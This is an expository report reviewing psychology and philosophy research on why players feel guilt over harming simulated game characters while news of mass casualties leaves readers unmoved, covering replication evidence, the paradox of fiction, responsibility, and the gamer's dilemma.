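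The evidence on group size is more favourable to the original claims. Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many*, combined 95 samples totalling 13,259 people. On average, people intended to help larger groups less and did help them less. They also expected to feel less good about helping and thought their help would have less impact. But group size had no significant effect on empathic concern, so "compassion fade" may be a misleading name for the decline.

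The samples in this meta-analysis averaged about 140 people, compared with 1,835 in the later replication by Majumder and colleagues. If journals favoured small studies that found a decline, the meta-analysis's average effect would also be too large. A small decline in help is still plausible, and the American replication does not rule one out for real donations.

### Whether the replications were fair tests

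The failed replications used hypothetical money, which may have affected their results. The experiments on electric shocks found that people make different decisions when they believe the stakes are real, so Maier and colleagues' result does not settle what happens when people have five dollar bills in their hands. Hypothetical money is a weaker explanation for the failure to replicate the single-victim effect, because Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, which also used hypothetical donations. In the Swedish experiments, the gap between one child and two was larger with hypothetical money than with real money.

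The original studies also used mostly students, while Majumder and colleagues recruited adults online in 2019. They thought this was unlikely to explain the different results because online samples have reproduced many other findings. If the effect does depend on testing Israeli students in the early 2000s, it can't explain much about how people in general respond to disasters.

Familiarity could matter too. Many people have often seen appeals with a photograph of a needy child, and some may have heard of the research itself. Small and colleagues' results suggest that people who know about the effect give less to Rokia. Familiarity could therefore make the effect disappear over time, but nobody has shown that it explains the replication results.

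Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the children's faces in the photographs so that nobody could recognise them. In the original research, identification had a clear effect only when it included a picture, so the distortion may have weakened the feature that produced the effect. A repeat with clear photographs and no upper limit on donations would address two of the stronger objections.

Culture seems a less promising explanation. In *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015) reported that people with more collectivist values, which emphasise interdependence, gave similar amounts to one child and to a group. If culture explains the difference, the preference for one child should be strongest in individualistic societies. The United States is usually considered one of the most individualistic, yet the American replication found no such preference.

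The effects may also be limited to certain people. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports a decline in concern for animals only among people who were not environmentalists. Differences like this could explain conflicting results, but researchers would need to predict them in advance and replicate them in new samples.

### Charity biases that still hold

The same kind of hypothetical online study has reproduced other findings about charity. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four studies with 1,403 Americans, who mostly divided money between pairs of charities. They published their plan for peer review before collecting data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

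Participants gave more to charities that helped people in their own country (d = 0.52). They preferred charities with lower overheads (d = 0.70) or lower past costs (d = 0.59), even when a new donation would do equal good at either charity. They also spread their money between charities when giving it all to one would have helped more people (d = 0.63 or 1.18, depending on the version). A preference for voluntary donations over taxes was weaker (d = 0.29), and the researchers questioned whether that test was valid.

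These experiments didn't test identified victims, but they make it harder to dismiss the failed replications just for using online participants and imaginary money. The comparison is imperfect because Chan and Feldman's participants could usually see both charities side by side, while participants in the victim experiments saw only one appeal. The preference for charities at home also fits Majumder's finding that Americans offered less to Russian children.

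### What is left of the puzzle

If names and photographs make almost no difference to donations, their absence from the news does little to explain why the newspaper reader is indifferent to the earthquake. Famous cases such as Jessica McClure's do not show otherwise, because the public hears about the named children who attract large sums and seldom about those whose appeals raise very little.

Scope insensitivity, the weak response to numbers, is enough to produce the puzzle. If the reader is about as concerned by 4,000 deaths as by one, concern per victim is about 4,000 times smaller in the larger disaster. Majumder and colleagues found no special advantage for a single child, but their result leaves scope insensitivity in place. They noted that participants' similar offers for one child and eight could themselves violate the principle that larger problems deserve more resources.

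The failed replications are weak evidence about how much a game character's face and voice contribute to the player's guilt. They did not measure guilt, and a photograph with a name is much less vivid than a character who moves and speaks.

| Claim | Original effect | Replication or later evidence | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identified victim gets more help than statistical victims | $2.83 against $1.17, real money (Small and colleagues) | Partial eta squared .000 (.000 to .003), hypothetical money (Maier and colleagues) | Average effect probably near zero; real donations less certain |
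| One identified child gets more help than eight | 52.9 against 29.9 shekels, hypothetical; 6.37 against 3.22, real (Kogut and Ritov) | No significant difference, hypothetical money (Majumder and colleagues) | Doubtful |
| Help falls as the number of victims rises | 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor for one, two and eight children, real money (Västfjäll and colleagues) | Average decline across 95 samples (Butts and colleagues); no significant decline from one child to eight (Majumder and colleagues) | Unsettled; any decline is probably small |
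| Help grows much less than the number of victims | Similar offers for one and eight unidentified children (Kogut and Ritov) | Similar offers again, though with a $5 limit (Majumder and colleagues) | Well supported when people see one appeal at a time |

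## Explaining why a simulated victim can move people more than a real statistic

The player's guilt and the newspaper reader's indifference probably have different causes. The player sees someone suffer and feels responsible for it, even though she knows nobody is hurt. The reader has done nothing to feel guilty about, and his pity grows very little with the number of victims. Psychologists have also suggested, on weaker evidence, that people cannot imagine thousands of minds, suppress feelings that might cost them money, and see no point in helping.

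### Emotion without belief

In 1975, the philosopher Colin Radford asked how we can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina when we know that she never existed. Three claims each seem plausible, but they cannot all be true:

1. We feel real emotions about fictional characters.
2. We can feel real emotions about someone only if we believe that she exists.
3. We do not believe that fictional characters exist.

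Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction. Radford concluded that our emotions about characters are natural but incoherent. Many later philosophers deny that they are incoherent, because vividly imagining a harm seems enough to upset people. Kendall Walton instead questioned whether we really feel these emotions. His example is Charles, who shrieks and clutches his chair as a green slime in a horror film oozes towards the camera. Charles knows he is in no danger and does not run away. Walton thinks that Charles's heart really is pounding, but that he is afraid only within a game of make-believe.

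On this view, the player's guilt is also part of a game of make-believe. But Charles stays in his seat, whereas the player acts on her guilt by reloading an earlier save and sparing the character. If guilt can motivate her like this, it looks more like the real emotion than Walton suggests. A defender of Walton could reply that sparing the character is make-believe too. Questionnaires cannot settle this, because a player would presumably give the same answers either way.

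Robson and Meskin (2016) argue in *Videogames as Self-involving Interactive Fictions* that playing a game makes things true of the player within the story. If Bill controls Spider-Man and defeats the villain Galactus, a friend can naturally say that Bill beat Galactus, but it would be odd to tell someone watching *Doctor Who* that he had just beaten the Daleks. They compare BioShock, a game in which players can murder children called little sisters, with *Man Bites Dog*, a film in which a camera crew becomes complicit in a killer's crimes. Viewers of the film may feel guilty about their own reactions, but they have no part in its murders, whereas a player who kills a little sister is a murderer in the game's story.

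This gives the player something to feel guilty about. It also fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that players felt guiltier the more they saw the character's actions as their own. However, Robson and Meskin rely mainly on how players talk, and "I killed her" could be shorthand for a claim about pressing buttons. Robson and Meskin find this reading unlikely because players say such things when they are absorbed in the story.

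In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) describes a more primitive response. She begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors believe it is safe, or they would not step onto it, but some are terrified anyway. Gendler says they have an "alief", an automatic state that combines a representation of something, a feeling about it and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk, the alief's content is roughly "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!"

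Two of the experiments she discusses, both by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues, resemble the player's situation. In one, people threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked than at neutral faces, although they knew a dart cannot hurt someone through a picture. In the other, participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labeled one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison." They were still reluctant to use sugar from the second bottle. They did not believe or even imagine that it contained poison, so Gendler thinks neither belief nor imagination can explain their reluctance. A player who tells herself that the character is not real may be in much the same position as someone reading the word "not" on the label.

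Alief explains well why people flinch at simulated harm or find a mock attack stressful, but it explains guilt less completely. In the torture-camp experiment, players on both sides shot at soldiers on a screen, but those defending the camp felt guiltier. An automatic response to seeing someone shot should not depend much on which side the player is on. The difference makes more sense if players also judge their actions within the story.

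Philosophers dispute whether we need the concept of alief. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims. Both sides accept that people can react strongly to things they know to be harmless, so the dispute matters little for explaining the player's reaction.

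Alief might explain the newspaper reader's response, which make-believe cannot, because the reader believes that the earthquake happened. Gendler cites psychological research suggesting that emotional processing is largely the same whether a scenario is real or imagined, and that the strength of a response depends mostly on the strength of the stimulus. If so, a pleading voice would move people more than the printed number 4,000, however firmly they believed the number.

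"Largely indifferent" may be too strong a description of how people respond to real harm. The men in Lengersdorff's scanner study found pictures of real violence more unpleasant than game violence, although the real pictures may have been more graphic. Research on charity appeals is a bigger problem for the explanation, because names and photographs hardly changed average donations. But even a photograph is a much weaker stimulus than a character who moves and begs.

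### Responsibility

A simpler explanation of the player's guilt is that she shot the character, while the reader did not cause the earthquake.

The reader might have failed to help, but people usually treat failing to prevent a harm as less serious than causing it. Psychologists call this omission bias when the outcome and the intention are the same in both cases. In an experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), students read about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. The opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version the player recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent chooses it himself. Many students judged the recommendation worse. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with American adults and found the same bias.

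These participants were judging someone else, so it is an inference that people feel less guilty about their own omissions. The inference is plausible, particularly for a distant disaster, where the reader is one of millions of people who could have sent money and did not. No single death depends on his decision, and nobody will trace one back to him.

People sometimes feel guilty about harm they could not have caused. Doosje, Branscombe and colleagues (1998) asked Dutch students about their country's colonial rule in Indonesia, which ended before they were born. The students reported some guilt on behalf of their country. Among those who read an account of both good and bad aspects of colonial rule, students who identified less with the Netherlands felt guiltier than those who identified more. Perhaps those who identified more used the good aspects as an excuse.

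Collective guilt suggests that a person needs some connection to the wrongdoer, but not necessarily a causal one. The reader might therefore feel guilty if his own government had killed 4,000 people in an air raid. An earthquake has no wrongdoer for him to be connected to. (He might feel some guilt if he thought that his country had blocked aid or sold the victims unsafe buildings.)

The responsibility account is probably the best explanation of why the player feels guilt and the reader does not. But it does not explain why the reader feels so little pity, or why the number of victims can make so little difference when someone is clearly responsible, as with the negligent dentist in the experiment by Konis and colleagues.

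### Feeling and calculation

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, offer an explanation for why concern doesn't grow as harm increases. They distinguish two ways of deciding how much something is worth. In valuation by feeling, people consult their emotional reaction to it. In valuation by calculation, they consider how much of it there is. People who rely on feeling notice whether there is any harm but are largely insensitive to how much there is.

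In one of their experiments, students imagined that researchers had found endangered pandas, and said how much they would donate to save them. Some students read about one panda and others about four, and they saw each panda as either a dot or an appealing picture. Students who saw dots offered nearly twice as much for four pandas as for one, which gives a sensitivity exponent of a little under 0.5. Those who saw pictures offered about the same for one as for four, so their exponent was close to 0.

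Another experiment tried to change how students thought by first having them either solve arithmetic problems or answer questions about their feelings. They then said what they would pay for a set of five or ten music CDs. Students who had done arithmetic offered more for the larger set, while those who had answered questions about their feelings did not.

According to Hsee and Rottenstreich, when people judge value by feeling, it jumps with the first victim and then stays almost level as the number of victims grows. Comparing donations for one panda and for four is not enough to establish this pattern, because a shallow curve would also give similar amounts for both. The donations were hypothetical too.

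*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* offers a possible explanation, with evidence that emotional reactions are better at ranking options than at measuring how far apart they are. The newspaper reader could therefore feel that an earthquake is worse than a bus crash without feeling how much worse it is. This would also help explain why people pay more attention to numbers in joint evaluation, where they have something to rank.

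Valuation by feeling explains why 4,000 deaths do not feel 4,000 times as bad as one, but not why they would feel *less* bad than shooting one character in a game. If the first victim produced a feeling that did not grow with more victims, the news should still produce at least as strong a reaction as a single victim would. To explain the reader's weak response, we have to add that a number in a newspaper produces barely any feeling.

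This addition creates a difficulty. In the panda experiment, students who saw dots were more sensitive to the number of animals than those who saw pictures, presumably because they were calculating. A newspaper report resembles the dots more than the pictures, so the reader ought to be sensitive to the death toll. His judgement may be, since he would say that 4,000 deaths were much worse than 40 if someone asked him. But he can calculate how bad the earthquake is without feeling anything about it.

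It is doubtful whether calculation would also make him more generous, since a similar arithmetic task did not increase donations to statistical victims in Small and colleagues' research.

### Imagining many minds

People may easily take the perspective of one person but find it impossible to take the perspectives of 4,000. If so, the character in the game has an advantage over the earthquake victims because there is only one of her. Two teams have looked for evidence of this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood oxygen.

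In *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020), Ye, Heldmann and colleagues played 20 short stories to 21 young adults in a scanner. An actor read each story like a radio newscast. Some stories described neutral events, such as a museum guide copying artworks, and others very distressing ones, such as a rape. Each event happened to either one person or many.

The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that other researchers have linked to taking someone's perspective, was more active during stories about one person, whether the stories were neutral or distressing. The right anterior insula, which researchers have linked to sharing other people's emotions, responded to how distressing a story was but not to the number of people in it. Ye and colleagues concluded that the limit is more on understanding other minds than on sharing other people's emotions.

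The experiment did not measure concern or helping, so it cannot show that the difference in brain activity leads to indifference. It used 20 stories of four types, so differences between particular stories might also have affected the results. A story about one person can describe what she does and wants in more detail than a story of the same length about thousands, and the brain may have responded to that detail.

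Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, tested many more group sizes and added a comparison with money. They analysed brain scans from 25 people living in Britain, tested in 2019. Each participant read 200 brief headlines based on real events. Each headline gave a number of people, a country and a cause of danger. The number ranged from one to tens of thousands, and half of the headlines were about Britain. After two seconds, the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared.

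The headlines were mixed with 100 trials in which participants might lose some of their million "credits", which were entries in a draw for two £50 prizes. The researchers looked for brain regions where activity rose or fell with the logarithm of the number at risk.

| What was at risk | Change in brain activity as the number increased |
|---|---|
| Participants' own credits | Rose in visual areas and part of the prefrontal cortex; fell nowhere |
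| Lives in Britain | Fell in many regions, including some linked to thinking about other people; rose nowhere |
| Lives abroad | Rose in a visual area; in several other regions, highest for middling numbers and lower for one life or more than 500 |

The pattern for lives abroad is less certain than the others because the researchers tested for it after seeing it in their graphs, although earlier theories had also suggested it. The comparison with money has a different weakness, which is that participants risked their own credits but strangers' lives, so the experiment changed both what was at risk and who would suffer the loss. Putting a stranger's money at risk would have been a better comparison.

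The University of Sussex's announcement, *University of Sussex neuroscientists reveal limits of human compassion for global crises* (Harris, 2026), describes the result as a "collapse of response". This description is misleading if it means that people stopped caring. The paper also found that when participants learned the outcome, the difference between the brain's responses to death and survival increased with the number of victims in all three regions the researchers had chosen in advance. After the scan, participants also rated headlines as more negative when they involved more people.

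Participants' spending did not collapse either as the number of lives at stake rose. In a separate task, they imagined being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 flood projects. On average, they gave £13,175 to save one person in Britain and about £76,000 to save 10,812, which gives an exponent of about 0.19. The spending limit must explain part of this low exponent, because anyone who valued each life at £13,175 would have reached the limit at eight lives. But the average amount per life had already fallen to £2,972 for five lives, when only two or three of the 25 participants gave the maximum. These decisions show scope insensitivity even though participants were thinking about budgets and could see the numbers.

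As the number of lives increased, brain activity fell and spending rose slowly. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler suggest that the drop in brain activity might reduce how much people spend per life, while other mental processes partly make up for it. This is possible, but the scans cannot establish it. The same brain region is involved in many mental processes, so lower activity could reflect less compassion, less effort to picture the scene or less interest in the headline. The researchers also did not change participants' brain activity to see whether their decisions changed, and 25 people are too few to test whether those whose activity fell most were the least generous.

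Neither experiment included a simulated victim. Limits on imagination might help explain why the reader feels no more for thousands of people than for a few, but they don't explain why the reader feels guilty over a character with no mind.

### Avoiding costly feelings

On the previous account, people are unable to feel compassion for large numbers of victims. Cameron and Payne (2011) proposed that people can feel it but avoid it, because it could be expensive and upsetting. The newspaper reader might stop himself from caring about the earthquake because he senses that caring would oblige him to give money. The player has less reason to do this, since nobody will ask her to donate to a game character.

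*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) describes the original test, in which Cameron and Payne showed 120 people either one child or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan affected by civil war. They told some participants to expect a question about how much they would donate, and didn't mention donations to the rest. Participants who expected the question felt more compassion for one child than for eight, while the others felt more for the eight. People apparently could feel more for a larger group, and lost that feeling only when it might cost them money.

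Hagman and colleagues repeated this experiment online with 1,177 Americans and did not find the pattern. Participants felt somewhat more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers had mentioned a donation (partial eta squared = 0.020). The interaction between the number of children and the mention of a donation was almost zero (p = 0.913). Participants' moods also worsened more after seeing eight children, but the number of children did not significantly affect hypothetical donations.

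The replication is a weaker test of the theory than its size suggests, because the instructions hardly changed what people expected. About 67% of those told about the donation question expected a request for money, but so did about 59% of those not told. Pictures of needy children probably make people think of charity appeals anyway. Even if avoiding costs were a strong influence, an eight-point difference in expectations might be too small to reveal it.

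To get around this, Hagman and colleagues compared people who said they had expected a request to donate with people who said they had not. Both groups felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and those who expected a request felt slightly more compassion overall. The theory predicts the opposite, but the researchers did not assign expectations at random, and compassionate people may be more likely to think about donating.

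In two further experiments by Cameron and Payne, compassion fell as the number of victims rose among people who were good at controlling their emotions or had been told to control them. Hagman and colleagues did not repeat these experiments, but they gave some participants a questionnaire about difficulties in controlling emotions. The answers did not predict how people responded to one child or eight. Several members of Hagman's team had previously argued for the rival view that emotional capacity is limited, so another replication by researchers with no stake in the dispute would be useful. For now, the theory has little reliable support as an explanation of the reader's indifference.

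This explanation does not fit the player very well either. Players often avoid guilt, for instance by telling themselves that it is just a game, although the guilt would only make the game less enjoyable. If people suppress feelings even when they have so little to lose, the lack of a donation request cannot explain why the player feels guilty.

### A drop in the ocean

People may also care less about a large disaster because they think they can't do much about it. The player can save the only victim by reloading the game. The reader could send $50, but thousands of people would still be dead and many more would still need help.

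The reader is right not to donate if the money would achieve nothing, but it is a mistake to think a donation is ineffective because many others would still need help. If $50 would buy one family a tent, the family benefits just as much whether ten other families need tents or ten thousand do. In *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015), Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga reported that people felt less good about helping children when reminded of other children they could not help. The title refers to the false sense that one's help is ineffective.

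This account fits the meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, in which people expected to have less impact on larger groups. It also fits the preference for sending the water plane to a small refugee camp. Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2015) found that perceived impact best explained people's preference for helping a larger share of those in need, while emotional reactions were more closely tied to the preference for identified victims. They inferred this from statistical relationships between people's answers, which cannot prove causation.

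Perceived inefficacy better explains why people do not help than why they do not feel. People at a funeral can be distraught about a death that nobody can prevent. Participants in the Sussex scanner experiment were equally unable to help whether a headline was about one person or thousands, so perceived inefficacy cannot easily explain why their brain activity varied with the number.

### Which accounts fit which reaction

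| Explanation | Player's guilt | Reader's indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Make-believe | Explains what the guilt is about | Does not apply, since the reader believes the news |
| Alief | Explains the immediate distress | May explain why a bare number has little effect |
| Responsibility | Explains why the feeling is guilt | Explains the lack of guilt, but not the lack of pity |
| Valuation by feeling | Explains why one victim can be enough | Explains why pity grows so little with the number |
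| Limits on imagining minds | Adds little | Possible, but brain scans alone cannot show it |
| Avoiding costly feelings | Fits poorly | Doubtful after the replication |
| Perceived inefficacy | Adds little | Explains a lack of help better than a lack of feeling |

Alief comes closest to explaining both reactions, because it makes the strength of a feeling depend on what people see and hear. But alief alone doesn't explain why the player feels guilt while someone watching her play feels pity. Explaining that difference also requires responsibility. Something like valuation by feeling is needed too, to explain why a film of a hundred victims would not be a hundred times as upsetting as a film of one.

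Consider a case that the opening pair leaves out. An engineer learns from a written report that her mistake caused a dam to fail and killed 4,000 people she never saw. Together, the three predict that she would feel terrible guilt because she knows she is responsible, even though the victims are only a number to her, but that she would feel hardly any guiltier than if the number had been 400.

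## Deciding whether harming a simulated character can be wrong

A player who shoots a character in a single-player game has probably done nothing wrong, because nobody is hurt. Her guilt may still be warranted if she acted out of real contempt for the people the character represents. Whether the act is wrong also depends on whether another person controls the character and whether the character could have experiences of its own. Even unwarranted guilt can be useful or reflect well on the person who feels it.

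### The amoralist argument

Players often answer criticism of virtual violence by saying that it's only a game. Montefiore and Formosa (2022), in *Resisting the Gamer’s Dilemma*, call this the amoralist view. Applied to guilt, it gives the following argument:

1. An act is wrong only if it harms someone.
2. Shooting a character in a single-player game harms no one.
3. So shooting the character is not wrong.
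4. Guilt is fitting only if the person who feels it has done something wrong.
5. So guilt over shooting the character is misplaced.

An emotion is fitting if it matches the facts, as fear matches danger.

The first premise is too strong. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong. The people in FeldmanHall's experiment who kept their money while believing that someone else was receiving painful shocks arguably did wrong too, although the shocks were fake. An amoralist can repair the premise by saying that an act is wrong only if it harms someone or if the person doing it intends, expects or risks harm. The repaired argument still implies that the player does nothing wrong, because the player knows that the character is not real, but it no longer excuses people who are merely lucky that their victim turned out to be unreal.

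### Effects on real people

Perhaps harming characters makes players treat real people worse. Kant made a similar argument about animals. He thought we have no duties to them because they are not rational, but that cruelty to them makes us less able to fulfil our duties to people. *Simulated Killing*, a chapter in an ethics textbook, applies his argument to games and concludes that whether harming a character is wrong depends on how playing affects the player.

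The evidence on whether violent games make players more aggressive or less empathetic is mixed. Montefiore and Formosa cite a 2015 American Psychological Association review that linked the games to both, but they add that the effect on aggression is not large. Lengersdorff's brain-scan study found hardly any loss of empathy after two weeks of violent gameplay.

Even with clearer evidence, effects on other people would not account for everything that critics object to. The textbook chapter describes a hypothetical prison where experiments have shown that child killers become calmer and more willing to join educational programmes after using virtual reality headsets to act out their fantasies. If only the effects on real people matter, the warden should hand out the headsets. Some readers will doubt that the benefits would last, but anyone who would still object if they did must think that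 something else is wrong with the simulation.

The Kantian argument also doesn't match what the player feels guilty about. She feels bad about what she did to the woman who was pleading, not about how she might treat her colleagues later. And if she feels bad enough to reload the game, her sympathy seems intact.

### What the act expresses

The philosopher Christopher Bartel argues in a 2020 essay that harmless acts can express attitudes that deserve criticism. It would mean little if he burned a photograph of his grandfather to get rid of clutter, but if he did it out of malice, we could criticise the malice even though a photograph cannot feel anything.

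Bartel applies this to Red Dead Redemption 2, a game in which players can attack a woman campaigning for the right to vote. Some players posted videos of themselves beating her unconscious, with titles such as "Beating up annoying feminist". One of Bartel's readers objected that the real problem was advertising the violence. Bartel replied that someone who did the same thing in private would be a closet misogynist whose attitude was just as open to criticism.

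This reply shows that the attitude can be bad without an audience. It doesn't show that the virtual beating is an additional wrong, since a man who despises feminists has the same fault on days when he doesn't play. Bartel thinks that hours of such play also reinforce the attitude, but this is a claim about effects and needs its own evidence.

It's also hard to read someone's attitudes from what they do in a game. The philosopher Garry Young distinguishes idle fantasies, which people enjoy without wanting to do the real thing, from surrogate fantasies, which stand in for something they do want to do. Two players could press the same buttons, one enjoying an idle fantasy and the other a surrogate one. Bartel accepts that motives matter. When a reader asked about a player who reluctantly kills a saintly character to get a valuable item, he answered that this would not be objectionable.

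On his account, then, most players who feel guilty have little reason to. Bartel says he has never been able to harm the Little Sisters in BioShock because he feels too guilty. Someone who reacts this way is unlikely to be acting out of malice, while a player who enjoys cruelty for its own sake may feel no guilt.

### Harm to the people depicted

A depiction can also insult or endanger real people. *Sexual Violence in Virtual Reality*, a review of research, describes Custer's Revenge, a 1982 Atari game in which the player's reward was to sexually assault a Native American woman tied to a post. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that making inequality erotic makes it harder for women to achieve equality. Stephanie Patridge argues that how people treat a group in real life gives some images of that group a social meaning that players can't cancel by saying it's only a game.

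These arguments are strongest when a game draws on an existing prejudice. They don't show that shooting an anonymous simulated soldier is wrong, and they may count more against the people who make and sell a game than against someone who plays it alone. Montefiore and Formosa also note that there is little direct evidence about how enacting virtual assaults affects attitudes to real ones.

The target can also be an individual. One of Bartel's readers imagines learning that a friend has secretly spent more than 1,000 hours killing characters that look like the reader. He would be horrified, but he might laugh if a group of friends showed him the same game as a joke. Bartel points him to Tillson's *Is it distinctively wrong to simulate doing wrong?* (2018), which treats such play as a form of disrespect. The two cases suggest that what the players think of the real person matters a great deal.

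### Harm to people who act through avatars

In 1993, the journalist Julian Dibbell described an attack in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. A user called Mr. Bungle ran a program that let him attribute actions to other people's characters, and he used it to describe them in sexual and violent acts without their owners' consent while other users read along. One woman whose character he had used told Dibbell that she later cried while writing about the attack. An administrator eventually deleted Mr. Bungle's account.

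Nobody was physically hurt, but the amoralist's second premise is false here because the characters belonged to real people who were distressed. This was real harm done through a simulation, not simulated harm in this report's sense, so Mr. Bungle was right to feel guilty if he did.

People who join an online shooting game expect other players to shoot at their avatars. *Crossing the Fictional Line* (Montefiore and Formosa, 2023) describes Mildenberger's argument that virtual killing in multiplayer games is objectionable only when someone uses it to deliberately upset others without their consent. This condition explains why a friendly match is harmless and Mr. Bungle's attack was not. But it may be too narrow, since someone could also upset another player through carelessness.

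### The gamer's dilemma

Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, observes that people hardly object to virtual murder, which some might compare to taking a pawn in chess. The amoralist argument permits virtual murder because it has no real victim, but the same reasoning would permit a player to act out the sexual abuse of a child, a conclusion many players would reject.

By virtual murder, Luck means making one's character kill another in circumstances that would count as murder if the game world were real. The victim is an adult controlled by the computer, and the player is a mentally competent adult. He defines virtual child abuse in a similar way. Rouillé (2024), in *Ludic resistance*, sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

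1. Virtual murder is permissible.
2. There is no relevant difference between virtual murder and virtual child abuse.
3. Virtual child abuse is not permissible.

Luck considered several ways to deny the second claim and found none convincing. Virtual child abuse might encourage real abuse, but he did not think the evidence was strong, and people have the same worry about virtual violence. Killing in games might be a harmless part of competition, but players often kill bystanders for no advantage, and a designer could make abuse necessary to win. Children deserve special protection, but this shows only that abusing a child is worse than abusing an adult, not that it is worse than murdering an adult.

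**Child pornography.** In 2012, Bartel proposed that virtual child abuse is child pornography, whereas virtual murder is not, as IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma* explains. But one of the main reasons child pornography is wrong is that making it involves abusing real children, and making a computer-generated scene doesn't. A defender of the proposal would need another reason why the images are wrong, such as the attitudes they encourage.

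Some philosophers think that virtual murder and virtual abuse seem different only because people imagine them in different kinds of game. Ali, in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* (2015), distinguishes storytelling games, where the plot may require a terrible act, from simulation games, where players freely choose it. Ramirez (2020) instead emphasises realism, arguing that a virtual act is morally significant when choosing it feels much like choosing the real thing. This depends on how closely the player's view and controls match those of someone really doing it, and on how closely the game world follows real-world rules. People may judge the two acts differently because they picture virtual murder as cartoonish and virtual abuse as realistic.

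Montefiore and Formosa test these explanations with How Low Will You Go?, an imaginary game. Its murder and abuse modes become equally realistic and give players equal freedom as the levels rise. Montefiore and Formosa expect players to accept murder at some levels where they would reject abuse. If so, context cannot fully explain the difference. A survey by Formosa and colleagues (2023) partly supports both sides, since people's judgements depended on both how realistic the act was and which act it was.

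In *The Grave Resolution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, Luck (2022) argues that some wrongs are too grave to treat lightly, partly because they are also forms of oppression. The dilemma also arises outside games, since people enjoy murder mystery parties but would be appalled by a party based on child abuse. Montefiore and Formosa object that graveness doesn't match people's reactions. Many players would accept a game in which they murder people sadistically to gain an advantage, but not one in which they repeatedly mock a disabled child, although the murder is much graver. Courts also tend to punish murder at least as severely as sexual violence.

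**Self-repugnance.** Tom Coghlan and Damian Cox (2023) focus on what players should feel about themselves. They begin with a texting driver who thinks he has run over a pedestrian, then finds that he hit a roll of carpet. He may still feel guilty about texting, but remorse for killing no longer fits because he has killed nobody. Remorse does not fit a murder in a single-player game for the same reason.

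Coghlan and Cox think disgust is different, because a vivid depiction of something disgusting can be disgusting even if it is invented. They argue that people can vividly imagine suffering and its aftermath, but not what it is like to be dead, so repugnance fits depicted torture or sexual abuse in a way that it need not fit a depicted killing. In their view, when the player directs the torture or abuse, the repugnance should also extend to the player, and this makes the game wrong to play.

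Coghlan and Cox illustrate this with a mission in Grand Theft Auto V. As one character, the player shoots a possibly innocent man at a party. As another, the player tortures a helpless man who begs for mercy. Critics and players objected much more to the torture, as their account would predict.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the depicted act to the player. Someone who orders real torture is repugnant because a real person suffers. A novelist also chooses to have a character commit torture, and an actor may perform it, but we don't usually conclude that they should find themselves repulsive. Players may differ because they take part for fun, but then the objection is largely to their enjoyment, as Bartel's is. Coghlan (2025), in *Integrity and the Gamer's Dilemma*, has since connected these self-directed emotions to integrity.

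**Explanations that do not rely on a moral difference.** Rouillé accepts that there is no relevant moral difference between the two acts. He compares people's refusal to play at child abuse with readers' resistance to a story that says killing a baby was right because she was a girl. Readers can attribute that claim to a narrator they disagree with, but players refuse to play because they cannot distance themselves as easily from their own character. Montefiore and Formosa suggest that cultural and artistic conventions may explain why people react differently to the two acts. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's *Splintering the gamer’s dilemma* (2020) instead gives a psychological explanation, which includes the motives people expect players to have.

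Any of these explanations could be correct without settling what players may do. *Framing the Gamer's Dilemma* (2024) distinguishes between finding out where people's intuitions come from, using the dilemma to test moral theories, and using it to guide action. If the intuition comes from convention, we still have to decide whether the convention is worth keeping.

None of these solutions has won general agreement. *Dark Patterns Meet the Gamer's Dilemma* (Montefiore and Formosa, 2025) argues that, by focusing on extreme content, the debate has left out the ethics of game systems. A game with innocent content could still harm real players, for example by manipulating them into spending more than they intended.

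The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an act is always permissible if it has no victim. It gives much less support to the player's guilt, because most proposed solutions try to show why virtual child abuse is wrong while leaving ordinary virtual killing permissible.

### Whether the character itself could matter

All of this assumes that the character cannot be a victim. In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Tomasik thinks this is not quite certain. He argues that characters differ from animals in degree rather than kind, since both are built from simple physical processes. Some characters pursue goals, track damage through hit points, and act to avoid losing them. He writes that present-day characters "might be a grain of sand" if human sentience is a boulder.

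Tomasik doesn't think all characters are alike. The squirrels in one game written in fewer than 400 lines of code move at random and never try to avoid harm. The Hammer Bros. in Super Mario Bros. turn to face Mario and eventually chase him, so it makes some sense to describe them as having a goal. But he acknowledges that the same is true of search engines and corporations. Anyone who counts goal-directed behaviour as morally relevant may have to give them some weight too.

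Goals and hit points may not be enough to make harming a character wrong. A hit-point counter records damage to a character, but a car's fuel gauge also records a loss, and losing fuel is not bad for the car. Tomasik could reply that the counter affects what the character does next, and that animal brains also consist of processes that affect behavior. The disagreement is then about which processes amount to feeling, and there is no generally accepted answer.

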